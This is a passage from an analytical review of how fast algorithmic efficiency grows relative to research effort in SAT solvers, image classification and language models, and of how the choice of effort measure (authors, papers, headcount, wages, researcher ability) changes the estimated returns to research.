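The intervals are far narrower than the prior, which is surprising for an update on one number. This is partly because the model also needs a prior for the initial pace of progress. Erdil and colleagues centered that prior on the steady path, where the growth ratio equals r, so the medians end up fairly close to the ratios. They acknowledge that this choice has a significant effect.

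The assumption could matter a lot, as the Stockfish estimates show. Stockfish's growth ratio was 2.4, but the fitted model placed it far from the steady path and gave an r of 0.825. If the gap were proportionally as large for SAT solvers, their r would be about 1.4, near the bottom of the interval.

The separate estimates of λ are also hard to believe. The median for SAT is 2.14, which means doubling the number of researchers would more than quadruple the rate of progress. Duplicated work should keep λ below 1, and the Stockfish estimate was 0.39. The 90% interval for SAT runs from 0.39 to 11.3, so the data barely constrain λ.

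### What one average cannot test

A single average is not enough to compare models with and without research effort, as was possible for Stockfish. The half-Cauchy prior assumes that λ is positive, so the posterior cannot be evidence that more authors led to faster progress. A single average also cannot show whether progress slowed as efficiency rose, which is the main evidence for diminishing returns. Erdil and colleagues still prefer the Bayesian method to the plain growth ratio because it gives a range, but they call the results tentative.

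The 90% intervals also don't account for errors in the data, because the calculation treats the efficiency gain and the author counts as exact. This matters most for SAT solvers, the only one of the three fields whose interval lies entirely above 1. With the 20-fold hardware speedup in place of Moore's law, the SAT growth ratio falls from 4.17 to 1.8. The ratios for linear programming and reinforcement learning are only slightly below 1.8, and their intervals extend well below 1.

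## Computer vision: the usual starting point for forecasts

Computer vision is the fourth field for which Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress. Forecasters often start from its r of about 1.4 and adjust it, because training an image classifier is much more like training a language model than writing a SAT solver is. That estimate uses one of two published measurements of how quickly the compute needed to train image classifiers fell. With the other measurement, r is below 1.

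### Matching AlexNet with less computing

Both measurements use ImageNet, a standard test in which a program learns from about 1.28 million labeled photographs and then classifies new ones. Top-1 accuracy is the share of photographs for which the program's first guess is right. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which any of its first five guesses is right. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet did so well on this test that it set off a wave of interest in neural networks.

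Hernandez and Brown measured how much computing later networks needed to match AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1%. They compared 16 networks, mostly by training public versions. They calculated the computing by multiplying the operations per image, the number of images, and the number of passes through the images. AlexNet needed 90 passes at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 4 passes at 0.39 billion. Multiplying the two reductions gives a factor of 44 in seven years, or one doubling every 16 months (0.52 log points a year).

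The trend depends on only six networks, AlexNet and the five that successively lowered the record. Hernandez and Brown gave no uncertainty range, but their checks suggest how far the result could move. AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes. If its designers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold and the doubling time 17 or 18 months. The training schedule mattered more, since smoothing it often raised measured efficiency by a factor of two to four, with no meaningful change in final accuracy. At first, many networks had matched AlexNet on exactly the 31st pass, when the schedule abruptly cut the size of each correction to the network.

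Efficiency improved at a similar rate for a harder target. Matching ResNet-50, a more accurate network from 2015, took a tenth of the computing after four years, which means efficiency doubled every 17 months. The computing needed to run a finished classifier fell at a similar pace, halving every 13 to 15 months. This matters for the feedback loop, which depends on how much computing it takes to run a model, though Hernandez and Brown had few data points on this.

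### Fitting one formula to 124 models

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, did not retrain any networks. They collected the reported top-1 accuracy of 124 models, estimated the computing behind each one, and fitted a formula for accuracy, P:

$$P = \sigma(C)\,\sigma(D), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

$$C = \alpha_1 + \alpha_{\text{year}}\,(\text{year} - 2012) + \alpha_{\text{compute}} \log(\text{compute})$$

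D has the same form as C, with the number of training images in place of computing. Both factors lie between 0 and 1, so a shortage of either computing or images limits accuracy. The full model also includes random noise.

The formula treats better methods as equivalent to extra computing. Each year raises C by α_year, as does multiplying computing by exp(α_year/α_compute). The best-fitting values are 0.159 and 0.154, so a year of progress is equivalent to about 1.03 log points of computing, or a doubling roughly every eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu also refitted the model to many resampled versions of the data. The published figure of nine months comes from the average doubling time across these fits, which was 8.95 months.

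The 95% interval runs from 3.55 to 25.40 months, so it easily includes 16. Erdil and Besiroglu had few models from the early years, and the data could not support a separate estimate of progress for each year. They assumed a constant rate instead and warned readers not to conclude that progress had been steady.

### Why nine months instead of sixteen

Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that AlexNet's accuracy is too easy a target. Newer methods appear to save little computing at an easy target because an old network can reach it with only a little more, whereas the old network might need an enormous amount to reach a hard one. For several levels of accuracy, Erdil and Besiroglu used their fitted model to calculate how long the required computing took to halve.

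| Top-1 accuracy | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 |
| 70% | 7.46 |
| 80% | 6.71 |
| 84% | 5.35 |
| 88% | 0.67 |

The choice of target matters a lot near 88% top-1 accuracy but very little near AlexNet's level of about 63%, where the model implies a halving time of around 7.6 months. An easy target therefore can't explain most of the gap between 9 and 16 months. The similar result for ResNet-50 also counts against this explanation.

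The extreme value at 88% arises because, in the formula, accuracy can never exceed the data factor, σ(D). For 2012 methods and AlexNet's number of images, that factor is about 86%, so according to the model, no amount of computing would have got those methods to 88% with that many images. Near such a limit, a slight improvement in method replaces a huge amount of computing.

They also suggest that Hernandez and Brown missed improvements in the libraries that run neural networks on graphics processors, because new versions of old networks benefit from them too. But both studies measure computing mainly by counting operations. A faster library performs the same operations in less time, so it would lower Erdil and Besiroglu's figures only for models whose computing they inferred from training time.

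Gains that appear only at larger scale are a more convincing explanation. Hernandez and Brown tested every network at the small scale needed to match AlexNet, which hides the advantages of designs meant for more computing. VGG-11, for example, eventually becomes more accurate than AlexNet, but it needed 38% more computing to reach AlexNet's level, so by this measure it was less efficient. Erdil and Besiroglu also cite an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. He gave a miniature Vision Transformer, a design that does very well at large scale, the same computing as a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits, and it performed poorly.

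Erdil and Besiroglu used each model at the size its designers chose, so their estimate includes gains that depend on bigger machines. Their formula averages these gains into a single yearly multiplier that applies at every scale. As with chess engines, such gains would run out if the stock of computers were fixed, so a doubling every nine months may be too fast for forecasts that hold hardware constant.

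Better training methods may also explain part of the difference. Hernandez and Brown trained most of their networks with nearly the same settings, and their copy of AlexNet probably had better starting values than the original. Both choices leave progress in training methods out of their estimate. Erdil and Besiroglu excluded such re-implementations, so their estimate can include that progress.

Hernandez and Brown thought 44-fold could be a serious underestimate. Their measurement starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out the computing that AlexNet saved over earlier methods, which might have needed vastly more to perform as well. They also found faster progress in machine translation, where the computing needed to match a 2014 system fell 61-fold in three years.

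### From nine months to an r of 1.4

Erdil and colleagues used the nine-month doubling, equivalent to 0.92 log points a year, for 2012 to 2022. They measured research effort by counting the unique authors on papers that OpenAlex labels as both computer vision and deep learning. Their growth-ratio estimate of r is 1.45. The same Bayesian update they used for SAT solvers gives a median of 1.44 and a 90% interval of 0.82 to 2.42. The probability that r is below 1 is between 5% and 25%.

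Ho and Whitfill later obtained a median of 1.26, with a 90% interval of 0.73 to 2.09. They used the same two OpenAlex labels and the same Bayesian method with similarly loose priors, but counted papers instead of authors. They did this to give more weight to more productive researchers, who publish more papers.

This change could account for the lower value. Dividing 0.92 by 1.45 implies that the number of authors grew by about 0.64 log points a year, or 89%. If Ho and Whitfill kept the nine-month doubling, and their median is also close to the growth ratio, the number of papers grew by about 0.73 log points a year, or 108%. A rise in the number of papers per author would explain the faster growth in papers. An update of the database or a different choice of years could also have contributed.

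The difference between 1.44 and 1.26 is small compared with the effect of changing the doubling time. The table keeps the growth in authors at 0.64 log points a year and varies only the efficiency estimate.

| Efficiency doubling time | Log points per year | Growth-ratio estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| 3.55 months (fast end of the 95% interval) | 2.34 | 3.7 |
| 9 months (Erdil and Besiroglu) | 0.92 | 1.45 |
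| 13 months | 0.64 | 1.0 |
| 16 months (Hernandez and Brown) | 0.52 | 0.8 |
| 25.4 months (slow end of the 95% interval) | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The number of authors doubled about every 13 months, so r exceeds 1 only if efficiency doubled faster than that. Hernandez and Brown's efficiency doubling time of 16 months gives an r of about 0.8, or about 0.7 if effort is measured by papers instead of authors. These values are approximate because the 16-month figure covers 2012 to 2019, while the author count continues to 2022. If the number of authors grew faster in the early years, when deep learning was a small field, r would be lower over that shorter period.

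Uncertainty about the doubling time alone therefore allows values from 0.5 to 3.7. The published interval of 0.82 to 2.42 is narrower because it leaves this uncertainty out.

A broader author count could also raise the estimate of r. Requiring the deep learning label excludes vision researchers who used other methods. If a broader count grew by 0.4 log points a year, r would be 2.3 with the nine-month doubling time and 1.3 with the 16-month one. Judging whether r was above 1 requires deciding whose work to count, whatever the doubling time.

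### Using a 2012–2022 benchmark in 2026

ImageNet is no longer much use for measuring current progress. The trade publication R&D World reports that the best top-1 accuracy reached 91.5% in late 2024 and that improvement had slowed, a sign that models had little room left to improve on the test. Extending the vision estimate to 2026 would mean measuring efficiency near the accuracy ceiling, where the halving time in Erdil and Besiroglu's model fell from months to weeks.

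Research at the leading AI companies has also changed, and much of it now concerns reinforcement learning and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on a broad index of AI capabilities began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when this shift began. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

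But faster progress doesn't necessarily mean a different r. The index rises when companies use more computing, not only when their software improves, and research effort has been growing too. If growth in efficiency and effort sped up in the same proportion, the ratio of their growth rates would stay the same. The acceleration is a good reason not to project the nine-month doubling forward, but a much weaker reason to reject an r of 1.4.

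A more serious problem for the vision estimate is that the studies could barely detect an effect of better training data. Hernandez and Brown compared networks trained on the same photographs, and Erdil and Besiroglu counted images without judging their quality. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that most software progress may come from better data, and that much of the measured efficiency gain may come from a few changes that help more at larger scale. If language models improve mainly because companies find or create better training text, r for vision describes returns to a different kind of work.

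The case for still using the vision figure is that many of the discoveries were not specific to images. Hernandez and Brown credit the 44-fold gain largely to techniques they considered fairly independent of the task, such as residual connections, which let information skip over layers of a network. Ho and Whitfill note that language models also commonly use residual connections, a practice heavily inspired by work in computer vision. Language models have also improved at a similar pace, with the computing needed to match GPT-2 halving about every nine months.

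That agreement is only about the numerator of r. Using 1.4 for language models in 2026 also assumes that research effort on them grew about as fast as the number of vision authors did, which was 0.64 log points a year. If effort grew by more than 0.92 log points a year, r would be below 1 with the same nine-month doubling time.

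## Language models: a disputed rate of efficiency progress

Forecasters often assume that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Combining that rate with a count of published papers gives an r of 1.89. Later studies estimate much faster efficiency growth, of six to twenty times a year. But experiments on individual inventions suggest that much of the measured gain came from training ever larger models, and that increase in size could not continue on a fixed stock of hardware. With the same count of papers, these findings allow values of r from below 1 to above 5.

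### A scaling law that improves with time

The eight-month figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, who analyzed about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. For each model they had its loss on a standard collection of text, which measures how badly it predicts the next word. A scaling law describes how loss falls as a model gets more parameters (N) and trains on more text (D). Ho and colleagues added progress over time by letting each parameter and each word of text count for more every year:

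$$L = \frac{a}{(N e^{nt})^{p}} + \frac{b}{(D e^{dt})^{q}}$$

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, n and d are the growth rates of efficiency in using parameters and text, respectively, and a, b, p and q are constants. A later model therefore behaves as if it had more parameters and more training text than it really had.

Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations. Multiplying N by e^(nt) and D by e^(dt) has the same effect as multiplying compute by e^((n+d)t), so efficiency grows at the rate g_A = n + d.

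Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula and tested each on models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That central estimate equals 0.99 log points a year, or a factor of 2.7, which later papers usually round to 3. Pooling the ten best versions gives a doubling time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

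The intervals are wide partly because later models also tended to be larger, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better methods on the loss from the effect of size. The formula also assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. Anson Ho, who helped lead the study and later reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI, called this argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

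### An r of 1.89 from counting papers

Ho and Whitfill estimated r for language models with the method they had used for computer vision. They measured research effort by counting papers that OpenAlex labels as both natural language processing and deep learning. Their median estimate of r is 1.89, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. Unlike their interval for vision, this one lies entirely above 1.

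If the estimate used the 8.4-month doubling time, and if its median is close to the growth ratio, the number of papers grew by about 69% a year (0.52 log points). At that rate, the 95% interval for the doubling time alone would allow a growth ratio from 1.1 to 3.5. Whitfill's ninefold correction would reduce the central ratio to about 0.2.

Counting papers also leaves out unpublished work at AI companies, where research inputs have grown faster. Cunningham and colleagues assume that staff and computing at leading companies both triple each year. With the rounded threefold rate of efficiency growth, this gives an r of exactly 1.

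### Newer estimates of efficiency growth

Text prediction is only an indirect measure of what people want from a language model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, instead used scores on tests of mathematics, coding, reasoning and other skills. Individual tests soon become too easy to distinguish new models, so the study combined 38 of them into a single capability scale covering 179 models. It then related capability, C, to the computing used in training, F:

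$$C = k \ln F + b$$

The slope k is the gain in capability from one extra log point of computing, and b represents the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k).

The study estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family differ in size but share the same training methods, so differences in capability should come from computing. The average k was 0.168. Among models that set new capability records, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing that rise by the average k gives 1.77 log points, or about sixfold growth in efficiency each year.

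The result depends heavily on k. The first two Llama families give rates of fivefold and fourfold a year, but Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold. Its capability rose less with computing, so the formula attributes more of the progress to methods. The study describes the Llama 3.1 result as suspicious but finds no strong reason to exclude it. The study's full range of estimates runs from no progress to fiftyfold growth.

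A third approach picks a level of capability and tracks the least computing any model has needed to reach it. Aaron Scher of the MIRI Technical Governance Team, part of a nonprofit that studies AI risks, used this method in 2025. According to Epoch AI, his median estimate was a 16-fold efficiency gain a year, and his overall best guess was 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

Such estimates can depend on very few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that gain were repeated every month for a year, efficiency would grow more than 200-million-fold. Taking the median across many capability levels limits the influence of such cases, but each trend is still estimated from a handful of models.

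The 700-fold gain on GPT-2 is also measured against a fixed target, but a much easier one. Cunningham and colleagues express it as the fall in training time needed to match GPT-2's loss. Faster hardware would also shorten training time, though they attribute the whole fall to better algorithms. They also say a fuller measure would include practical capabilities as well as text prediction.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly factor | Log points per year | r if papers grow by 0.52 log points |
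|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Training needed to match GPT-2's loss, 2019 to 2026 | 2.5 | 0.94 | 1.8 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Computing needed for a given loss, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 | 0.99 | 1.9 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Computing needed for a given capability, from record-setting models | 6 | 1.79 | 3.4 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | Computing for all stages of training | 10 | 2.30 | 4.4 |
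| Scher, median | Computing needed to catch up with an earlier capability | 16 | 2.77 | 5.3 |

The higher rates do not necessarily mean that methods improved faster than the 2024 study found. That study deliberately excluded post-training, the stage in which developers teach a finished text predictor to follow instructions or solve problems step by step. Benchmark scores capture some of the gains from post-training, but they also rise when developers train specifically for the tests, which can exaggerate progress in everyday use.

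The last column is only a rough guide because it applies the same growth in papers to every period. If research effort grew faster in recent years, the newer efficiency rates would give a lower r than the table shows. Moving from threefold to tenfold growth would only about double the growth ratio, because the change in log points is from 1.10 to 2.30. This is less than the several-fold increase in estimates of r that Epoch AI suggests.

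Much of the uncertainty arises because companies rarely disclose how much computing power they used to train recent models, particularly for post-training. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still used the threefold rate from 2024 in their main calculation and listed the tenfold estimate as an alternative.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

Catch-up progress lets developers match an existing model with less computing, while frontier progress lets them build a better model than any before it with the computing they already have. If a new method cut the computing needed for every level of capability by the same factor, the two would be equal. For example, a sixfold saving on an old model would also let the largest existing computers train a model as good as one that would previously have needed six times their capacity.

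Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, makes catch-up progress faster than frontier progress. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT with 3% of its training compute. That is a more than 30-fold saving if we exclude the compute used to train BERT itself, as efficiency estimates usually do. Developers still had to train BERT first, so distillation alone could not have produced a better model than BERT on the same computers.

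Ho and colleagues (2025) therefore excluded models known to be distilled. They also tried selecting the models with the best methods for their size, whether or not those models set capability records. This raised their estimate of efficiency growth from sixfold to ninefold a year, which shows how much the choice of models can affect the estimate even without distillation.

A growth ratio estimated from catch-up progress is too high for a feedback loop on fixed hardware if the loop requires AI systems to become better researchers. Catch-up gains are more relevant if the loop runs more copies of systems that are already good enough, although that loop depends on the efficiency of running models rather than training them.

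### Gains that grow with the size of the training run

A tenfold yearly gain in efficiency seems surprisingly large compared with the changes in how developers build models. It would imply that efficiency rose about a million-fold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet Epoch AI notes that their designs are not very different.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without particular inventions to find the source of the efficiency gains. Most individual changes reduced the computing needed by less than half, and all the changes they tested reduced it by less than 90% in total. The savings also overlapped, so a model that combined the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient as the older design, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

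Switching from LSTMs to Transformers improved efficiency much more in larger training runs. Until 2017, the leading language models were mostly LSTMs, networks that process text one word at a time. The Transformer, which compares many words at once, then replaced them. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at several sizes and found that the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching a fairly easy loss target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. Extrapolating to the larger training runs of 2017, they estimated that it was about 77 times as efficient.

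This pattern can produce steady growth in measured efficiency long after a discovery. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, using figures from an earlier version of the study, puts the Transformer's advantage over an LSTM at about 6 times for a run of 10^15 operations and 28 times for one of 10^17. The advantage therefore slightly more than doubles with each tenfold increase in computing. The computing used for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, or tenfold every 20 months. If the pattern continued and nobody discovered anything new, efficiency would still double about every 18 months relative to an LSTM, but it would not grow relative to the Transformer.

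The second change whose benefits grew with scale was a new way to divide computing between a larger model and more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most extra computing into model size. In 2022, the Chinchilla study by Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Following the 2020 advice did little harm in small training runs but wasted more computing as runs got larger.

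Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the inventions they examined raised efficiency 3,360-fold between 2017 and 2023, at the computing scale developers had reached by 2023. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla correction for another 3.7. Together they make up 88% of the gain on a log scale.

These totals come from very small experiments. The largest Transformer in the scaling tests had about 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the results are extrapolated across roughly five more orders of magnitude of compute. The Chinchilla figure assumes that developers had followed the earlier advice. The total also includes a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, and assumes this gain is the same at every scale. Forethought cites two studies that found sevenfold and twentyfold gains,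 with larger gains in larger runs.

If the general pattern is right, it lowers r for fixed hardware, because gains that depend on larger training runs would run out, as with chess engines and image classifiers. Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months when training runs grew as they did historically, but would have doubled only every 13 months if they had stayed at 10^18 operations. The slower rate is 0.64 log points a year, which lowers r from 1.9 to about 1.2, assuming the same growth in papers. Cunningham and colleagues interpret the study as showing that efficiency grew by a factor of only 1.5 a year at small scale, which would give an r of about 0.8.

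Even these fixed-scale rates depend largely on the Transformer. Dividing the total gain of 3,360 times by the Transformer's 352 leaves only 9.5 times from everything else, or 0.38 log points a year over six years, which would give an r of about 0.7. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* similarly attributes perhaps a tenfold gain beyond the Transformer to improvements in the core learning algorithm since 2018, though it relies heavily on Gundlach and colleagues. Whether r exceeds 1 on fixed hardware may therefore depend on how often research produces something as important as the Transformer, which cannot be determined from a record with only one such discovery.

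Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme model to show how a fixed supply of computing could stop progress. In the model, capability is C = min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is the computing used for training. Better algorithms raise capability until A reaches T. After that, capability stays at T² even if algorithms keep improving.

But researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected computing to keep growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that, with a fixed stock of computers, researchers would look for ways to get more from the runs they could do, as some academic laboratories already do. Forethought adds that larger computers might make new kinds of algorithms useful. If a feedback loop began with runs of 10^32 operations, many discoveries might be available that would be worthless at 10^27. Either possibility could raise r above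 the value from past small-scale progress, but there is no measured rate for either.

### Gains from better data

Efficiency estimates account for the computing used in training but not for the quality of the training text. If a developer removes repetitive web pages and reaches the same performance with half as much computing, measured efficiency doubles even though the learning algorithm is unchanged. In the formula that Ho and colleagues (2024) fitted, this raises d, just as a better learning algorithm would. They acknowledge that their method cannot separate the effects of better text and better algorithms.

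Epoch AI's argument that data is important draws on work by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Developers have moved from largely unfiltered web pages to carefully selected text, much of it generated by other AI models and aimed at the tasks they want a model to perform. They also pay heavily for practice problems and expert-written answers. Surge AI, which supplies such data, had more than $1 billion in revenue.

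Epoch AI observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training computing. Unlike scale-dependent algorithms, better data can explain this improvement. However, some studies still found rapid progress after trying to exclude distilled models and AI-written text, so data may not account for the whole gain either.

Accounting for gains from data probably lowers the historical estimate of r, because a count of research papers omits much of the work behind those gains, including the work of hired experts and the computing used to generate text with larger models. If data work has half the weight in research effort and grew by 1 log point a year while papers grew by 0.52, total effort grew by 0.76 log points a year. The 8.4-month doubling time would then give an r of 1.3 instead of 1.9.

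Some of these gains may also be hard to repeat. Cunningham and colleagues write that filtering training text appears to give a one-time boost. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which claims that filtering helps small training runs but becomes less useful as compute grows, until training on all the text works best.

On fixed hardware, though, r could be higher than the scale-dependent results suggest, because better training data can improve a model without a larger training run. The values of 0.7 to 1.2 may therefore leave out an important source of progress. Cunningham and colleagues think AI systems could help design reinforcement-learning environments, the automatically scored practice tasks that developers use in post-training. If AI systems could do this well with little extra computing, more AI labor would keep producing efficiency gains after the benefits of larger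 training runs had stopped. But if generating useful data required human experts or ever larger models, those inputs would limit the gains.

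## How researchers are counted: headcount, publications, wages and quality

The r of 1.89 for language models comes from using the number of published papers to measure research effort. AI companies have added staff faster than the field has added papers, so measuring effort by headcount lowers r to about 1.2, even with the same rate of efficiency growth. Economists who study research across whole industries often divide research spending by wages instead, and some also adjust for researchers' ability. Each of these measures leaves something out, which can make r too high or too low.

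### Staff at AI companies

Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's staff has grown by about 0.85 log points a year since it released ChatGPT in November 2022, doubling every ten months. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites Davidson and colleagues (2026), who put headcount growth across AI laboratories at roughly 140% a year, or 0.88 log points, over the same period. The two figures probably overlap, since most counts of AI laboratories would include OpenAI.

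Total headcount includes salespeople, lawyers and customer support, who do nothing to make the software more efficient. Its growth matches the growth in efficiency researchers only if they remain a constant share of the staff. If total headcount grows by 0.85 log points a year while efficiency researchers fall from 20% of the staff to 10% over three years, their number grows by only 0.62 log points a year. If efficiency grows by 1.0 log point a year, r is 1.6 when calculated from the number of efficiency researchers and 1.2 when calculated from total headcount.

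A fall of that size could easily happen at a company building a sales operation from almost nothing, and it would make the headcount estimate of r too low. But it is hard to say who counts as an efficiency researcher, and job titles would miss much of the relevant work. An engineer who keeps a computing cluster running lets everyone else finish experiments sooner, and someone who removes bad training data may save as much computing as someone who designs a better network.

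Records of how staff spend their time would be more useful. Tadepalli, Favaro and Wright (2026) sorted Anthropic's model research and development into 378 kinds of task and weighted each by the staff time it takes. They published only aggregate shares, so outsiders can't use the list to separate efficiency research from other work.

The staff and efficiency figures also cover different periods. The staff figures begin in late 2022, when investment in the industry was growing rapidly, while the usual estimate of efficiency growth for language models covers 2012 to 2023. Dividing efficiency growth by staff growth assumes that efficiency kept growing at its old rate during the hiring boom. If efficiency growth sped up, r is higher than the calculated value.

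### Authors and papers

Publication counts include university researchers, whose discoveries AI companies use, and exclude sales staff. But if companies publish a smaller share of their research over time, the number of papers grows more slowly than the amount of research, and the estimate of r is too high.

The opposite error occurs when people publish more papers for the same research, for instance by splitting one result into three. In computer vision, the number of papers seems to have grown faster than the number of authors. If the extra papers per author contained no extra research, the author count is the better measure and r is about 14% higher.

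Erdil and colleagues describe a similar problem with patents, another common measure of research. A change in patent law can cause a surge in filings without any change in what researchers do. Progress then appears not to respond to effort, so the estimate of λ is too low.

### Spending divided by wages

Bloom and colleagues measured research labor by dividing research spending by the cost of a researcher, rather than by counting people or papers. Suppose a laboratory's yearly spending triples from $30 million to $90 million, while a researcher's pay rises by half, from $150,000 to $225,000. The original budget could pay for 200 researchers and the new one for 400, so research labor has doubled. An analyst who didn't adjust spending for wages would think research labor had tripled and would get an r 37% too low.

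These 400 are "effective" researchers, and the laboratory may employ far fewer people. As the OECD explains, the calculation gives the number of scientists the budget could support if all of it went on hiring. In practice, some of the money pays for equipment and materials. If half the laboratory's budget goes on computers and the other half on wages, it employs 200 researchers.

The result depends on whose wages the analyst uses. Erdil and colleagues explain that, for the whole American economy, Bloom and colleagues used the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. That would be a poor choice for AI, where companies compete for a small group of experienced people. Suppose a laboratory that spends its whole budget on salaries triples its spending, while AI researchers' pay doubles and other graduates' pay stays the same. The laboratory can employ only 1.5 times as many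 researchers, but dividing its spending by other graduates' pay gives three times as many. This overstates the log growth in research effort by a factor of 2.7 and understates r by the same factor.

Using AI researchers' own pay fixes this error but can introduce another, because scarce talent doesn't make computers more expensive. If half of the tripled budget goes on computing at unchanged prices, the laboratory has 1.5 times as many people and three times as much computing. Dividing the entire budget by AI pay treats both as having grown only 1.5 times, which understates the growth in computing and makes r too high.

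The reason pay rose also matters. If a company doubles salaries to keep its researchers, it gets no additional research for the money, so dividing spending by the new salaries correctly removes the increase. If it pays twice as much because it has hired better researchers, the same division removes a real increase in effort. Salary figures alone can't distinguish the two cases.

### When new researchers are weaker

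A growing field may have to hire people who are less suited to research than those already in it. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that this happened in the United States. The share of American workers employed in research has tripled since the 1960s, and they estimate that the average ability of researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017.

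Ekerdt and Wu inferred researchers' ability from their earnings. In surveys of college graduates, researchers who moved to other work earned less than those who stayed. The movers had probably been nearly indifferent between research and another career, so the marginal researcher seems to be less able than the average one. Ekerdt and Wu combined this comparison with changes in the spread of earnings since 1960 to estimate how average ability had changed. They also cite a study from Denmark, where the average IQ of new PhD students dropped substantially after a 2002 policy expanded enrollment.

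The effect on r follows from splitting effort into two parts. Effective effort equals the number of researchers multiplied by their average ability, so its growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of the two, g_H for headcount and g_Q for ability:

$$r = \frac{g_A}{g_H + g_Q}$$

If average ability is falling, g_Q is negative, so the denominator is smaller than headcount growth alone and the true r is higher than the headcount estimate. For example, if a laboratory doubles its staff while average ability falls by 20%, its effective effort rises by a factor of 1.6. If efficiency doubles over the same period, the headcount estimate of r is 1 and the adjusted estimate is 1.47.

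Ekerdt and Wu find that correcting for the decline in researchers' ability makes predicted long-run growth in the American economy 1.85 times as high. In their version of the Jones model, λ is 1 and long-run growth equals r times labor force growth, so r rises by the same factor. They describe the decline as transitional because it should end when the share of workers in research stops rising.

Dividing a laboratory's payroll by its average salary gives the headcount again, so it does not remove this error. When average ability falls, average pay rises more slowly than pay for a given level of ability. For example, if the average salary stays the same while the researchers' average ability halves, the cost of a unit of ability doubles. To measure effective effort, the analyst needs to divide by the wage for a fixed level of ability.

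If ability at AI companies had declined as much relative to their growth, each doubling of headcount would have added only 0.54 doublings of effective effort. OpenAI's headcount growth of 0.85 log points would then amount to 0.46 log points of growth in effective effort, and an efficiency growth rate of 1.0 would give an r of 2.2 instead of 1.2.

But there is little reason to expect the same decline. The main cause in the American data was the expansion of college education over nearly six decades. The share of college graduates working in research fell, and Ekerdt and Wu find that this slightly raised researchers' average ability. AI companies may also have become more attractive to talented people as pay and prestige rose. If recent hires are better than earlier ones, effective effort has grown faster than headcount and r is below 1.2. Measuring ability by earnings is another weakness,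 since a person's salary may be a poor guide to how many useful research ideas they have.

The adjustment matters when AI does the research because additional copies of a model are as capable as the first. If ideas seemed harder to find partly because the researchers hired later were weaker, a historical estimate based on headcount could understate the returns to adding copies.

### Whose work to include

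Even perfect data on each researcher wouldn't settle whom to count. Suppose 1,000 people study language processing and ten of them start working on a new kind of model. A year later, 30 more people from the same field have joined them. A narrow count of people working on the new model has doubled twice, while a broad count of everyone studying language processing hasn't changed. Young fields often grow this way, so a narrow count tends to give a lower r.

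A narrow count of researchers is right if only the people counted contribute to progress, but they usually draw on ideas from elsewhere, which economists call spillovers. For example, language models use residual connections, which came from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill point out that counting all vision papers would not solve the problem, because many have nothing to do with language models.

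If s is the share of useful effort that comes from inside the narrow group, total effort grows at a weighted average of the two rates:

$$g_I = s\,g_{\text{inside}} + (1-s)\,g_{\text{outside}}$$

If half of the useful research comes from OpenAI's staff, which grows by 0.85 log points a year, and half comes from outsiders whose effort grows by 0.3, then total effort grows by about 0.58. With efficiency growing by 1.0, r is 1.7. If these growth rates continued, OpenAI's share would rise and total effort growth would approach 0.85.

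Ho and Whitfill think academic research inputs have probably grown more slowly than AI companies' inputs, so including the academic inputs would raise r. One reason they give for including less of this work is that outsiders often can't test their methods at the scale of the largest models, so their ideas may be less useful to the companies. The right value of s could therefore be well above what the outsiders' small share of computing would suggest, or well below it if a few academic discoveries matter a great deal.

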